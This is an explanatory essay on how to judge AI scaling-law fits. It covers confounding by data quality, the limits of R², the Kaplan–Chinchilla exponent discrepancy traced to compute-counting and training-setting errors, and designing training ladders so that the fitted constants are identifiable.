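# How to Tell Stable Regularities from Confounded Correlations in AI Scaling Laws

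## What a scaling-law fit claims and how it can mislead

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size, its training data, or the computation used to train it, each measured as a quantity. Developers fit these formulas to many small models and use them to plan large ones, which they can usually afford to train only once. Forecasters use them to estimate how much performance will improve as computing power grows further.

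The usual measure of a language model's performance is its loss, the average prediction error on text outside its training data. Lower is better. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens have a geometric mean of about one in seven.

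In scaling laws, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a rule of thumb relating them, C ≈ 6ND. Running one token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice that, so the total is about 6N per token. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The rule ignores computation that grows with the length of text a model reads at once, and Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law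 papers, warn that it may fail for models with very long contexts. In their own refits, using the rule instead of a fuller count made no visible difference.

### The formula and how researchers fit it

The most widely used form comes from the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would make errors, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The coefficients A and B set the initial sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

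Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Later attempts to refit their runs gave somewhat different constants, so these values are only illustrative. For Chinchilla's size and data, the parameter penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Doubling N would cut the parameter penalty by 21% without changing the floor or the data penalty. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor, here about 0.25.

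A curve of loss against compute alone also requires a rule for how N and D grow with C. If developers always choose the compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss for a given C, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^-(αβ/(α+β)), or about C^-0.15 with the published constants. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of about -0.15. A different rule changes the line. For example, if D stays fixed while N grows, the data penalty never shrinks and acts as a second floor on the loss.

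To fit a scaling law, developers first train a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe. The recipe is everything the developers choose: architecture, data, optimizer settings, and how these change with size. They record each model's final loss and search by computer for the constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. Then they put a larger N and D into the formula to predict the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They measured closeness with a function that limits the influence of outliers, and they started the search from a grid of initial guesses because the search can settle on a poor solution.

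Most studies have far less to work with. Among the papers Li and colleagues surveyed, most that reported the number of data points in a fit used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Most of the papers did not report validating their law in any meaningful way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook advice, which is to hold some runs out of the fit and to look at the residuals, the gaps between curve and points. A pattern in the residuals suggests that the formula leaves something out, such as a change in the data mixture.

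### Four uses of one curve

The least demanding use of a fitted curve is to describe the training runs that produced its data, which only requires the curve to pass close to the points.

A formula that describes existing runs well may still predict a larger run of the same recipe poorly. To predict well, it must keep its shape beyond the largest run in the fit, and the runs must determine its constants precisely enough that small errors don't grow. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula above to a large set of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and it matched them well, including those with the biggest budgets. They then refitted it to only the low-compute runs and used it to predict the losses of the high-compute runs, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were less accurate,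 and they got worse as the gap widened. Li and Maddison are proposing a rival formula, which gives them a reason to emphasize this weakness, but their test is simple and uses the data on which the original formula was built.

To predict a run of another recipe, the constants must also carry over to the new data or architecture, or shift by an amount known in advance. Often they don't. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), a study of how context sways language models of different sizes, gives an example. In the Pythia family, one measure of how false statements in the context affect the model falls with size along a power law with an exponent of -0.258, and the paper takes the very close fit as strong evidence for a precise law. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the same measure has an exponent of -0.330. The paper emphasises that the measure falls with size in both families, but the rates differ.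 A hundredfold increase in size would bring the measure down to 30% of its starting value with the Pythia exponent and to 22% with the Cerebras-GPT exponent.

The hardest question to answer with the curves forecasters usually have is how loss would change if compute alone changed. Nobody can raise C without raising N or D, and a bigger model often needs a different learning rate, so "alone" is best read as meaning that developers follow the same rule for those adjustments and keep everything else the same, including the sources of text, the filtering and the architecture. The fitted slope measures this effect only if nothing else that affects loss rose or fell with compute across the runs. If several laboratories all improved their data as they scaled up, a curve could predict well for all their recipes and still misstate the effect of compute. A well-controlled ladder of training runs can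 measure the effect for its own recipe, even if its constants hold nowhere else.

### Stable regularities and confounded correlations

A stable regularity is a relationship whose parameters stay the same, or change in a known way, when the training recipe or other conditions change. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to specify how the parameters change. It argues that a reversible transformation of the training data leaves a scaling law intact, while one that destroys information adds noise and raises the loss floor. With a correction for the lost information, a law fitted to general text or clean physiological signals predicted scaling on clinical notes and noisy mortality data, with data exponents within 3% of the correct values.

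*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that, within a class of scaling laws, changing the architecture or data changes the coefficients but not the exponents. In its theory, loss on the compute-optimal path falls with an exponent of one-sixth, close to the 0.15 above. The gap between Pythia and Cerebras-GPT does not contradict this hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns pre-training loss. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents are not necessarily universal, and that the power-law form may itself be an artifact of over-constrained fits.

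A confounded correlation can look the same on a plot as a stable regularity, but it holds in the observed data only because another factor varied with compute. That factor, called a confounder, influences performance, so the fitted effect of compute includes the confounder's effect.

Statisticians have an exact expression for how much undeserved credit compute gets. Economists know it as the omitted-variable formula, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces it to William Cochran in 1938, with a special case in Ronald Fisher's work of 1925. Let y be the logarithm of the reducible loss, x the logarithm of compute, and q the confounder, say the quality of the training data. Suppose the truth is

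y = b·x + g·q + noise

where b is the true slope and g is the effect of one unit of quality. Suppose also that quality rose with compute, by d units for each unit of log compute, apart from some deviations v:

q = d·x + v

Putting the second line into the first gives

y = (b + g·d)·x + (g·v + noise)

Someone who regresses y on x alone therefore gets

fitted slope = true slope + (effect of the confounder) × (its rise per unit of log compute)

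The bias is a product of two coefficients, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also describes it, so it disappears if either is zero. Data quality does not bias the slope if it stayed level across the runs, even if it strongly affects loss, nor does a factor that rose steeply but had no effect on loss.

The last bracket in the derivation is the scatter a reader sees around the line. The only part of the confounder it contains is v, the part that did not move with compute. The more closely quality followed compute, the smaller v is, so stronger confounding makes the fit look tighter.

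### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets better at filtering its text along the way. Compute by itself lowers the reducible loss as C^-0.05. Each one-point increase on a data-quality index lowers the base-10 logarithm of the reducible loss by 0.06, and the index rises by half a point with every tenfold increase in compute. Since -0.06 × 0.5 = -0.03, better data lowers the reducible loss by a further factor of C^-0.03. A regression on compute alone returns a slope of -0.08, the sum of the two exponents.

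The plot would show almost no sign of this. If quality typically differed from its trend by a tenth of a point and there were no other noise, the points would lie within about 1.4% of the line.

(The exponents are made up. Kaplan and colleagues did report a compute exponent of about 0.050, but for the whole loss with no floor subtracted, so it is not directly comparable.)

The table shows the reducible loss after further growth in compute, as a share of today's.

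| Growth in compute | Fitted curve, and actual result if quality keeps rising | Actual result if quality stops rising | Actual result if quality falls as fast as it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 100-fold | 69% | 79% | 91% |
| 1,000-fold | 58% | 71% | 87% |

The fit predicts 69% after the next hundredfold increase in compute. If the laboratory has run out of ways to improve its data, the result is 79%, and the forecast has overstated the improvement by about half. The error is larger when measured in compute. With data quality frozen, reaching 69% would take roughly 1,600 times today's compute, not the predicted 100 times.

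The right-hand column covers the case where data quality declines, which can also happen. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that scaling laws assume an ideal case in which data quality stays the same as the amount of data grows. Developers break that assumption when they use up the best text and turn to worse sources. A ladder trained during such a decline would give a slope that is too shallow, and its forecasts would underestimate what compute could do with good data.

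As long as compute and data quality keep rising together at the old rates, though, the confounded fit forecasts well, and better than the true slope would. For the next hundredfold increase in compute, the true slope of -0.05 would predict 79%, but the laboratory would report 69%. The fitted slope of -0.08 is therefore the right one for predicting how next year's model will score if both trends continue, but not for estimating the effect of extra compute alone. That effect matters if, for instance, a policy caps compute or a budget doubles while the data team stays the same size.

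A curve can predict new results accurately and still be confounded. If the laboratory fitted a curve to its four smaller models and used it to predict the largest, the prediction would be nearly perfect, because data quality had continued to rise in the largest run too. Only a run that separates model size from data quality can expose the confounding, such as a large model trained on the old data.

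### Four kinds of validity, and why a high R² settles none of them

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts a vocabulary from the social sciences for sorting these failures. The ideal experiment would train many full-size models with some change to the recipe and many without it, then compare the average outcomes. Nobody can pay for that at the scale of the largest models, so every practical study approximates it with a cheaper one that relies on assumptions. The paper sorts these assumptions by four types of validity. The scaling questions in this table are examples.

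| Type of validity | What has to hold | A scaling question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate from a limited number of noisy runs is close to the true value of what it estimates | Would the exponent come out the same if the ladder were trained again with new random seeds? |
| Internal | The association reflects a causal effect | Did compute produce the slope, or did better data that arrived with it? |
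| External | The effect carries over to the recipe that matters | Does a slope from models under 1 billion parameters hold at 100 billion? |
| Construct | The measured change and outcome stand for the ones in the question | Does a lower loss stand for better performance on the tasks people care about? |

The main threat to a scaling-law fit depends on where the runs came from. For a controlled ladder of small models, König and colleagues say the key threat is to external validity, and they observe that "there is a scaling law" is usually a claim about external validity, since it concerns what happens across scale. For observational fits, which use models that other people trained and published, the key threat is to internal validity, because so much else changed between one model and the next (their main example of a confounder is calendar time). The invented laboratory falls between these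 cases because it trained its own models but let the recipe drift.

People often defend a scaling law by quoting its R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted curve accounts for. A value of 1 means that every point lies on the curve. R² measures little more than how well the curve describes the points used to fit it.

A high R² is weak evidence even of statistical validity. Loss falls so steadily with scale that almost any declining curve will account for most of the variation, so a high value doesn't show that a second ladder of models would give the same exponent. It is stricter to decide beforehand what a fit has to achieve. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech with children and set their criteria for an adequate power law before they examined the results.

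R² is uninformative about internal validity, for the reason given in the derivation above. The invented laboratory's five points, with quality straying by a tenth of a point, have an R² of about 0.997 even though changes in the data account for more than a third of the slope.

A scaling-law fit can match its data closely and still lack external validity. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives losses for five compute-optimal models, spaced tenfold apart from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^22 operations. A plain power law with no floor fits these losses with an R² of 0.98. But at a hundred times the compute of the largest model, the power law predicts a loss of 1.61, while the formula gives 1.86. The prediction is even below the formula's floor of 1.69, the lowest loss it allows for any model. König and colleagues point out that small runs alone cannot establish whether a law holds across scale,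 and that someone has to train larger models to check.

R² cannot establish construct validity. A fit of loss against compute includes no task scores, so even a very close fit can't show whether lower loss means better task performance.

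## Checking whether training and counting choices produced the slope

The invented laboratory's confounder was the quality of its data. In a real ladder, it makes sense to check first for two confounders that are more ordinary: training settings that suit large models better than small ones, and the formula for counting compute. Either can change the slope even if the data and architecture stay the same. In the best-documented case, Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues over how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data.

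Both groups wrote the compute-optimal model size, N*, as a power of compute:

N* ∝ C^a

Since C ≈ 6ND, the best number of training tokens then grows as C^(1-a). The exponent a describes how the model size that gives the lowest loss grows with the compute budget. It differs from the exponent that describes how fast loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues measured a as 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to correct for training their small models with too large a batch. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

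The gap affects how to plan a larger training run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, got an exponent of 0.864 when they imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup. With that value, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model 53 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a = 0.5, the model and the data each grow tenfold.

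Developers followed the earlier advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and outperformed it on a large range of tasks.

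*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives formulas for the compute that the older rule wastes.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, the rule as that 2025 paper restates it gives a model of about 810 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula predicts that this model would have a loss of 2.05 and that a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about a fourteenth of the compute. With the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which refit the formula to their runs, the fraction is about a seventh.

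Chinchilla's results showed developers which rule to follow, but not why a careful study with a very clean fit had gotten the wrong slope.

### Removing the errors one at a time

To find the explanation, Porian and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected suspected errors one after another. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. The training data came from OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' data, and RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl that resembles about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. At each of 12 compute budgets, they plotted loss against model size and found the size with the lowest loss. The exponent a is the slope of a straight line through those best sizes, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes.

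| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 (R²) | a on RefinedWeb (R²) | Model growth for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 (0.998) | 0.835 (0.999) | 53 or 47 times |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 (0.998) | 0.706 (0.998) | 25 or 26 times |
| Warmup matched to model size | 0.603 (0.994) | 0.602 (0.993) | 16 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 (0.999) | 0.571 (0.998) | 14 times |
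| Batch size and optimizer tuned by size, no decay | 0.518 (0.998) | 0.497 (0.997) | 11 or 10 times |

Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last one drops the decay.

**The last layer.** A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with a layer called the head, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Looking up a row in the table takes almost no computation, but the head needs a full matrix multiplication for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of the parameter count N because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws" across models of different depths. They also left the head's computation out of the compute C. Porian and colleagues suggest this may have been because the head and the table shared the same weights.

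The head grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases along with it. The head therefore makes up a much larger share of small models. Leaving it out removed 93.5% of the smallest model's size and compute, but only 8.4% of the largest model's. This stretched the range of sizes in the ladder from 174-fold to about 2,500-fold. Because the count understated small models the most, the best model size seemed to grow faster than it did.

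**The warmup.** The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and during the warmup it climbs from near zero to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. A 5-million-parameter model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would use only about 100 million tokens, so the warmup would be more than 15 times as long as its whole training run.

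Small models therefore needed far more tokens than they should have to get past the warmup. After that, the best number of tokens grew slowly with compute, and nearly all additional compute seemed best used to make the model larger. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter instead. In a separate test on a 108-million-parameter model, warmups from a quarter to eight times that length changed the loss by less than 0.02, so the result doesn't depend on the exact rule.

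**Batch size and optimizer settings.** The batch size is the number of tokens a model processes before each update to its parameters. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tested many combinations of batch size, learning rate and β₂ on models of up to about 220 million parameters. β₂ controls how long the sizes of past gradients (the signals used to update each parameter) affect the optimizer's updates. They fitted trends to the best values on the smaller of these models and used the trends to choose settings for all the model sizes in the study. The tuned batch was about a thirteenth of the original size for the smallest model and two and a half times the original size for the largest. With these settings, the exponent was 0.518 on one dataset and 0.497 on the other.

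Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over a fixed schedule of about 131 billion tokens, whatever the length of run under study. A model measured partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, which makes short training runs look worse than they are. Porian and colleagues gave every run its own schedule, and the exponent fell by only 0.03. They then got an exponent of about 0.5 with no decay at all. Decay did lower the loss substantially, but a depends only on which model size wins at each budget, and the winner stayed nearly the same. (Hoffmann and colleagues wrote of the learning-rate "schedule", which could include warmup, but the experiment they cited varied only the decay.)

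### What replication and close fit missed

The uncorrected exponent appeared on both datasets with an R² of at least 0.998. Its 95% confidence interval on RefinedWeb was 0.82 to 0.85, far from 0.5. New data, new training runs and a tight fit did not expose the error, because every run used the same counting rule and the same fixed settings. When Porian and colleagues corrected the warmup, R² fell to 0.994 and 0.993, so anyone choosing between the two setups by R² would have kept the worse one.

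R² is also a poor guide for choosing between formulas. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula and a rival fitted the same runs with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, but the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to other model sizes was about three times the rival's.

The Kaplan-style results had visible warning signs outside the fit itself. On OpenWebText2, the supposedly best ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from about 2,600 down to 5 within one ladder, compared with 22 to 11 after all the corrections. Porian and colleagues also point out that in Kaplan and colleagues' plot, the best number of training steps at many budgets was close to or below the 3,000-step warmup.

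A plot of loss against compute would have hidden the problem. The long warmup and the large batch each raised the loss of small models by up to 0.5, while leaving out the head understated their compute. These errors nearly cancelled on that plot, so the curves from the uncorrected and fully corrected experiments almost overlap. But the same errors all pushed the slope of model size against compute in the same direction, so their effects added up.

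Porian and colleagues were hoping for an exponent of 0.5, and they tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. They could therefore have chosen settings that produced the exponent they wanted. But they estimated that tuning each model separately for each ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from the Kaplan value. They also did all of their tuning on RefinedWeb, and the settings carried over to OpenWebText2.

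More persuasive, I think, is what happened when they put errors back.

They kept the tuned optimizer settings but left out the head's compute again and restored the long warmup. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published after adjusting for batch size. The errors therefore account for both original numbers. All three together give roughly the measured 0.88, and the two that remain after a batch-size correction give roughly 0.73. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys published exponents, attributes the discrepancy to these three factors.

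### The rival account: parameter counting at small scale

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to counting only non-embedding parameters in a study of small models. They reached their main result without training any models, by taking Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as given and calculating what Kaplan and colleagues would have found by measuring it their way.

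From the list of Chinchilla-study models, they estimated how total parameters relate to non-embedding parameters, here written n:

N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

The second term is the embedding. It makes up half of the model when n is about 10 million, more than half when n is smaller, and a negligible part of very large models. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a = β/(α+β), which is 1/2 if α and β are equal. For a tiny model, though, N grows only as the cube root of n, so the parameter penalty shrinks with an exponent of α/3 as n grows. Replacing α with α/3 in the formula, with α and β still equal, gives a = 3/4.

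Between these extremes the relationship isn't a power law, but a straight line can still fit it well over a limited range. Pearce and Song fitted such a line to 20 simulated models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range in the Kaplan study. The slope was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

They then trained five very small models, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

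In both explanations, counting is the largest single cause and learning-rate decay matters little. In Pearce and Song's experiments, switching from the Kaplan study's decay scheme to the Chinchilla study's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a decrease. Tuning the learning rate mattered more. The exponent was 0.58 when all five models used the same learning rate and 0.49 when each used its best rate.

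The two papers disagree about whether counting choices are enough to explain the slope. Pearce and Song tried to explain a slope of 0.73 and reproduced it with counting choices alone. Porian and colleagues started from an unadjusted slope of 0.88, and correcting the count moved it less than halfway to 0.5. Their reproduction of 0.73 also included the long warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine.

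The training evidence favours the broader explanation. Porian and colleagues' experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's, and they tested training with and without the errors. Pearce and Song's derivation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct, so it can show that the two studies are compatible but not which one is right. Pearce and Song describe their account as the "first-order" reason and Porian and colleagues' findings as complementary, which seems fair.

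Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters, but if a model's embedding table and head are separate, a total that includes the table overstates compute, especially for small models. Porian and colleagues avoid this by counting the head but not the table. Counting the operations a model performs is a safer way to measure compute.

### Why some errors shift a curve and others tilt it

Suppose the parameter penalty is A/N^α, and a faulty count records every model at c times its real size. Writing M for the recorded size, M = cN, and the penalty becomes

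(A × c^α) / M^α

Multiplying by c changes the coefficient but not the exponent. On logarithmic axes, it moves every point sideways by the same distance, so the line keeps its slope.

Suppose the count omits a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones, so that M grows as N^s with s above 1. The penalty then falls as M^(-α/s), and the fitted exponent is too small. In Porian and colleagues' set of models, leaving out the head widened the range of sizes from 174-fold to 2,500-fold, which corresponds to an average s of about 1.5. With that s, a true α of 0.34 would give a fitted exponent of about 0.22.

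This is the omitted-variable formula in another form. An error that is the same percentage at every size doesn't change with compute, so it can't bias the slope.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this on the Chinchilla data. They noticed that the model sizes in Hoffmann and colleagues' table don't match the architectures listed beside them. For all 50 models, a standard formula gave a size that differed from the published one by 3.6% to 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law with the published sizes, the standard formula's sizes and a third set that matched most of the published sizes. The constants did not change significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

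They then introduced errors on purpose. Multiplying every model's size by the same number left α essentially unchanged and moved the recommended ratio up or down by the same factor at all budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed α more, because 40 million parameters is nearly the whole of the smallest model but a negligible fraction of the largest. With changes of up to about 40 million in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. If the data exponent were 0.366, as in the earlier refit, the corresponding values of a would run from 0.65 to 0.43. Subtracting parameters gave the high values of a, the same direction as the Kaplan error.

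Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizable errors. The results do withstand the counting discrepancies they found in the published table, which are fairly even across model sizes, but their additive test shows that the results would not withstand every possible error.

Porian and colleagues' compute formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another. The omitted part accounts for about 10% of compute for both the smallest and the largest model in their ladder, and up to about 17% in between. For the largest model, this is more compute than the head uses, yet including it hardly changed the exponents. It did raise the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's budget by about 16 billion parameters, because a slight change in slope adds up over an extrapolation of more than 20,000-fold in compute.

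Slopes of loss against compute are even easier to distort because the exponents are so small. Suppose loss really falls as C^-0.050, but a poor training setting raises the smallest model's loss by 10%, and this effect shrinks smoothly to zero as compute grows a thousandfold. The fitted exponent would be about 0.064, more than a quarter too large.

### Applying the check to another ladder

Someone judging a scaling-law fit can start by listing everything the developers held fixed across the ladder and everything their compute formula leaves out. They can then compare how large each item is for the smallest model and for the largest. Porian and colleagues' experiments are a worked example.

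| Choice | At 5 million parameters | At 901 million parameters | Fall in a after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head left out of compute | Misses 93.5% | Misses 8.4% | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Part of attention left out of compute | Misses about 10% | Misses about 9% | Almost none |
| Warmup of 1.57 billion tokens | 15 times a run at 20 tokens per parameter | 9% of such a run | About 0.10 |
| Fixed batch size | 13 times the tuned value | 0.4 times the tuned value | About 0.10, together with the next row |
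| Fixed learning rate | 0.2 times the tuned value | 1.25 times the tuned value | See above |

Settings whose effects change smoothly from one model to the next deserve the most suspicion. If a setting does gradually less harm across the series of models, the points still fall on a line, but the slope is different. A setting that ruined a single model would be easier to notice, because that model's point would be far from the line.

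The correction has to cover every model size in the fit. Correcting only the few worst models would replace a smooth error with a break in the middle of the data, and tuning only the largest model would make the error in the slope worse. A rule that scales with model size, such as one warmup token per parameter, applies the same correction to every model. After refitting, the difference between the old and new exponents shows how much of the slope came from the original choice. Restoring that choice and checking that the old exponent returns is a good way to confirm the result.

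Researchers can correct a count with arithmetic alone if the developers published their model shapes, but to correct a training setting they have to train the models again. Porian and colleagues' tuning runs used more compute than one of their fixed-schedule scaling experiments, though they later found that tuning models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, with about a fourteenth of the compute.

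If nobody can retrain the ladder, dropping its smallest models and refitting is a substitute that takes little compute. All three errors in the Kaplan setup shrink as models grow, so dropping the small models should shift an exponent that these errors have distorted. Hoffmann and colleagues probably reduced the distortion without having identified the errors, because most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. In Porian and colleagues' corrected ladder, a fit without the two smallest and the four largest of the 12 budgets gave an exponent of 0.489, close to the 0.497 from the full range.

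## Checking whether the runs determine the curve and predict larger runs

Even when the models are well tuned and the compute count is correct, a fit can fail in two ways. Many different curves may be consistent with the runs, and the fitting program returns only one of them. The curve may also fit the runs used to produce it but mispredict larger ones. An analyst can check for both problems without changing the training recipe.

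A constant in a scaling law is identifiable if other values would fit the available runs visibly worse. In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, whether the constants are identifiable depends heavily on how the developers chose N and D.

### Runs at one ratio cannot separate size from data

Suppose developers train every model in a ladder on 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N, and suppose that both exponents are 0.3. The reducible loss is then

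A/N^0.3 + B/(20N)^0.3 = (A + 0.407 × B) / N^0.3

The loss of every run in the ladder depends on A and B only through the sum A + 0.407 × B. This sum is 563 whether A and B are both 400 or A is 200 and B is 891. More runs at this ratio, or more precise ones, would not distinguish the two pairs, but runs at other ratios could, because the pairs give different losses there.

| | A = 400, B = 400 | A = 200, B = 891 |
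|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Reducible loss of the same model at 200 tokens per parameter | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter | 1 | About 145 |

The last row follows from the formula. When the exponents are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), so it is very sensitive to the split between A and B.

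Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, so the ratio between the parameter penalty and the data penalty changes slightly as models grow. The fit has to use that small change to separate A from B. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, the parameter penalty shrinks slightly faster, and the ratio changes by only about 15% over a fifteenfold range of model sizes.

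In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) worked out how the difficulty of determining A and B depends on the gap between the exponents. They measured this difficulty with the condition number, which compares the combined changes to A and B that quickly make the fit worse with those that barely affect it. At a condition number of 10,000, the runs determine the best-determined combination of A and B a hundred times as precisely as the worst-determined one.

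For a ladder at a single ratio, they prove that the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents and 14 model sizes, the condition number was between 1,000 and 10,000. That calculation treats the exponents as known. When all five constants were free, the computed confidence interval for A was roughly ten thousand times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient, which is A + 0.407 × B in the example above. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, but it is less severe because the exponents are further apart.

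A ladder of runs at one ratio does determine the combined coefficient, which may be all that developers need if they plan to train their large model at the same ratio. Kricheli and colleagues recommend reporting only that coefficient in such cases. Separating the loss due to model size from the loss due to data requires runs at other ratios.

A second ratio helps only if it is far from the first. If the runs determine the combined coefficient at each ratio to within 1%, ratios of 20 and 200 would give B to within about 13% in the example with A and B both at 400. Ratios of 20 and 25 would leave B anywhere between zero and about twice its true value.

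### Checking the design before training

Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that developers can apply before they train anything. It needs only the planned ratios, written k, and a rough value of β from earlier work:

variance of k^-β across the ratios ≥ (1 + average of k^-2β)² / 100

They accept condition numbers up to 100. At that value, the worst-determined combination of A and B is ten times less precise than the best-determined one.

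With β = 0.28 and with half the runs at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400, the left side is 0.0151, above the right side's 0.0123, so the design passes. With ratios of 20 and 100 instead, the left side is 0.0061, below the right side's 0.0128, so the design fails. The test is an approximation that ignores model sizes. For the same ratios of 20 and 100 on ten of their own model sizes, the exact condition number was 80, which is acceptable. They therefore advise computing the exact value for the planned runs before training.

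Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published designs for which they could recover the ratios, and 11 passed. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. A ladder for the OLMo models with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 failed, as did three designs that used a single ratio. Most of the 13 failures missed the target by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues describe the split between size and data in these cases as weakly determined, rather than the fit as unusable.

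To test whether the choice of training runs affects predictions, researchers trained small language models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined each of ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which gave ratios from below 1 to about 55. The researchers fitted four formulas to each design and predicted the same held-out runs, which used larger models or more data. The design with the wider range of ratios had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

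| Average R² | 12 fixed ratios | Varied design |
|---|---|---|
| On the runs in the fit | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| On held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |

The fixed ratios gave the closer fit but the worse predictions.

The 97.3% is less conclusive than it looks because the 1,500 comparisons reuse the same training runs with different random starts for the fitting program, so they measure variation in the fitting and not in the training. The fixed ratios also covered only a fivefold range, which made the fixed-ratio designs easy to beat. When Kricheli and colleagues compared designs with equal numbers of runs, and included only fixed-ratio designs that failed their test, the varied design won 68.5% of the time with the Chinchilla formula. On two of the five text collections, it won about half the time. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, it won 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due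 to chance.

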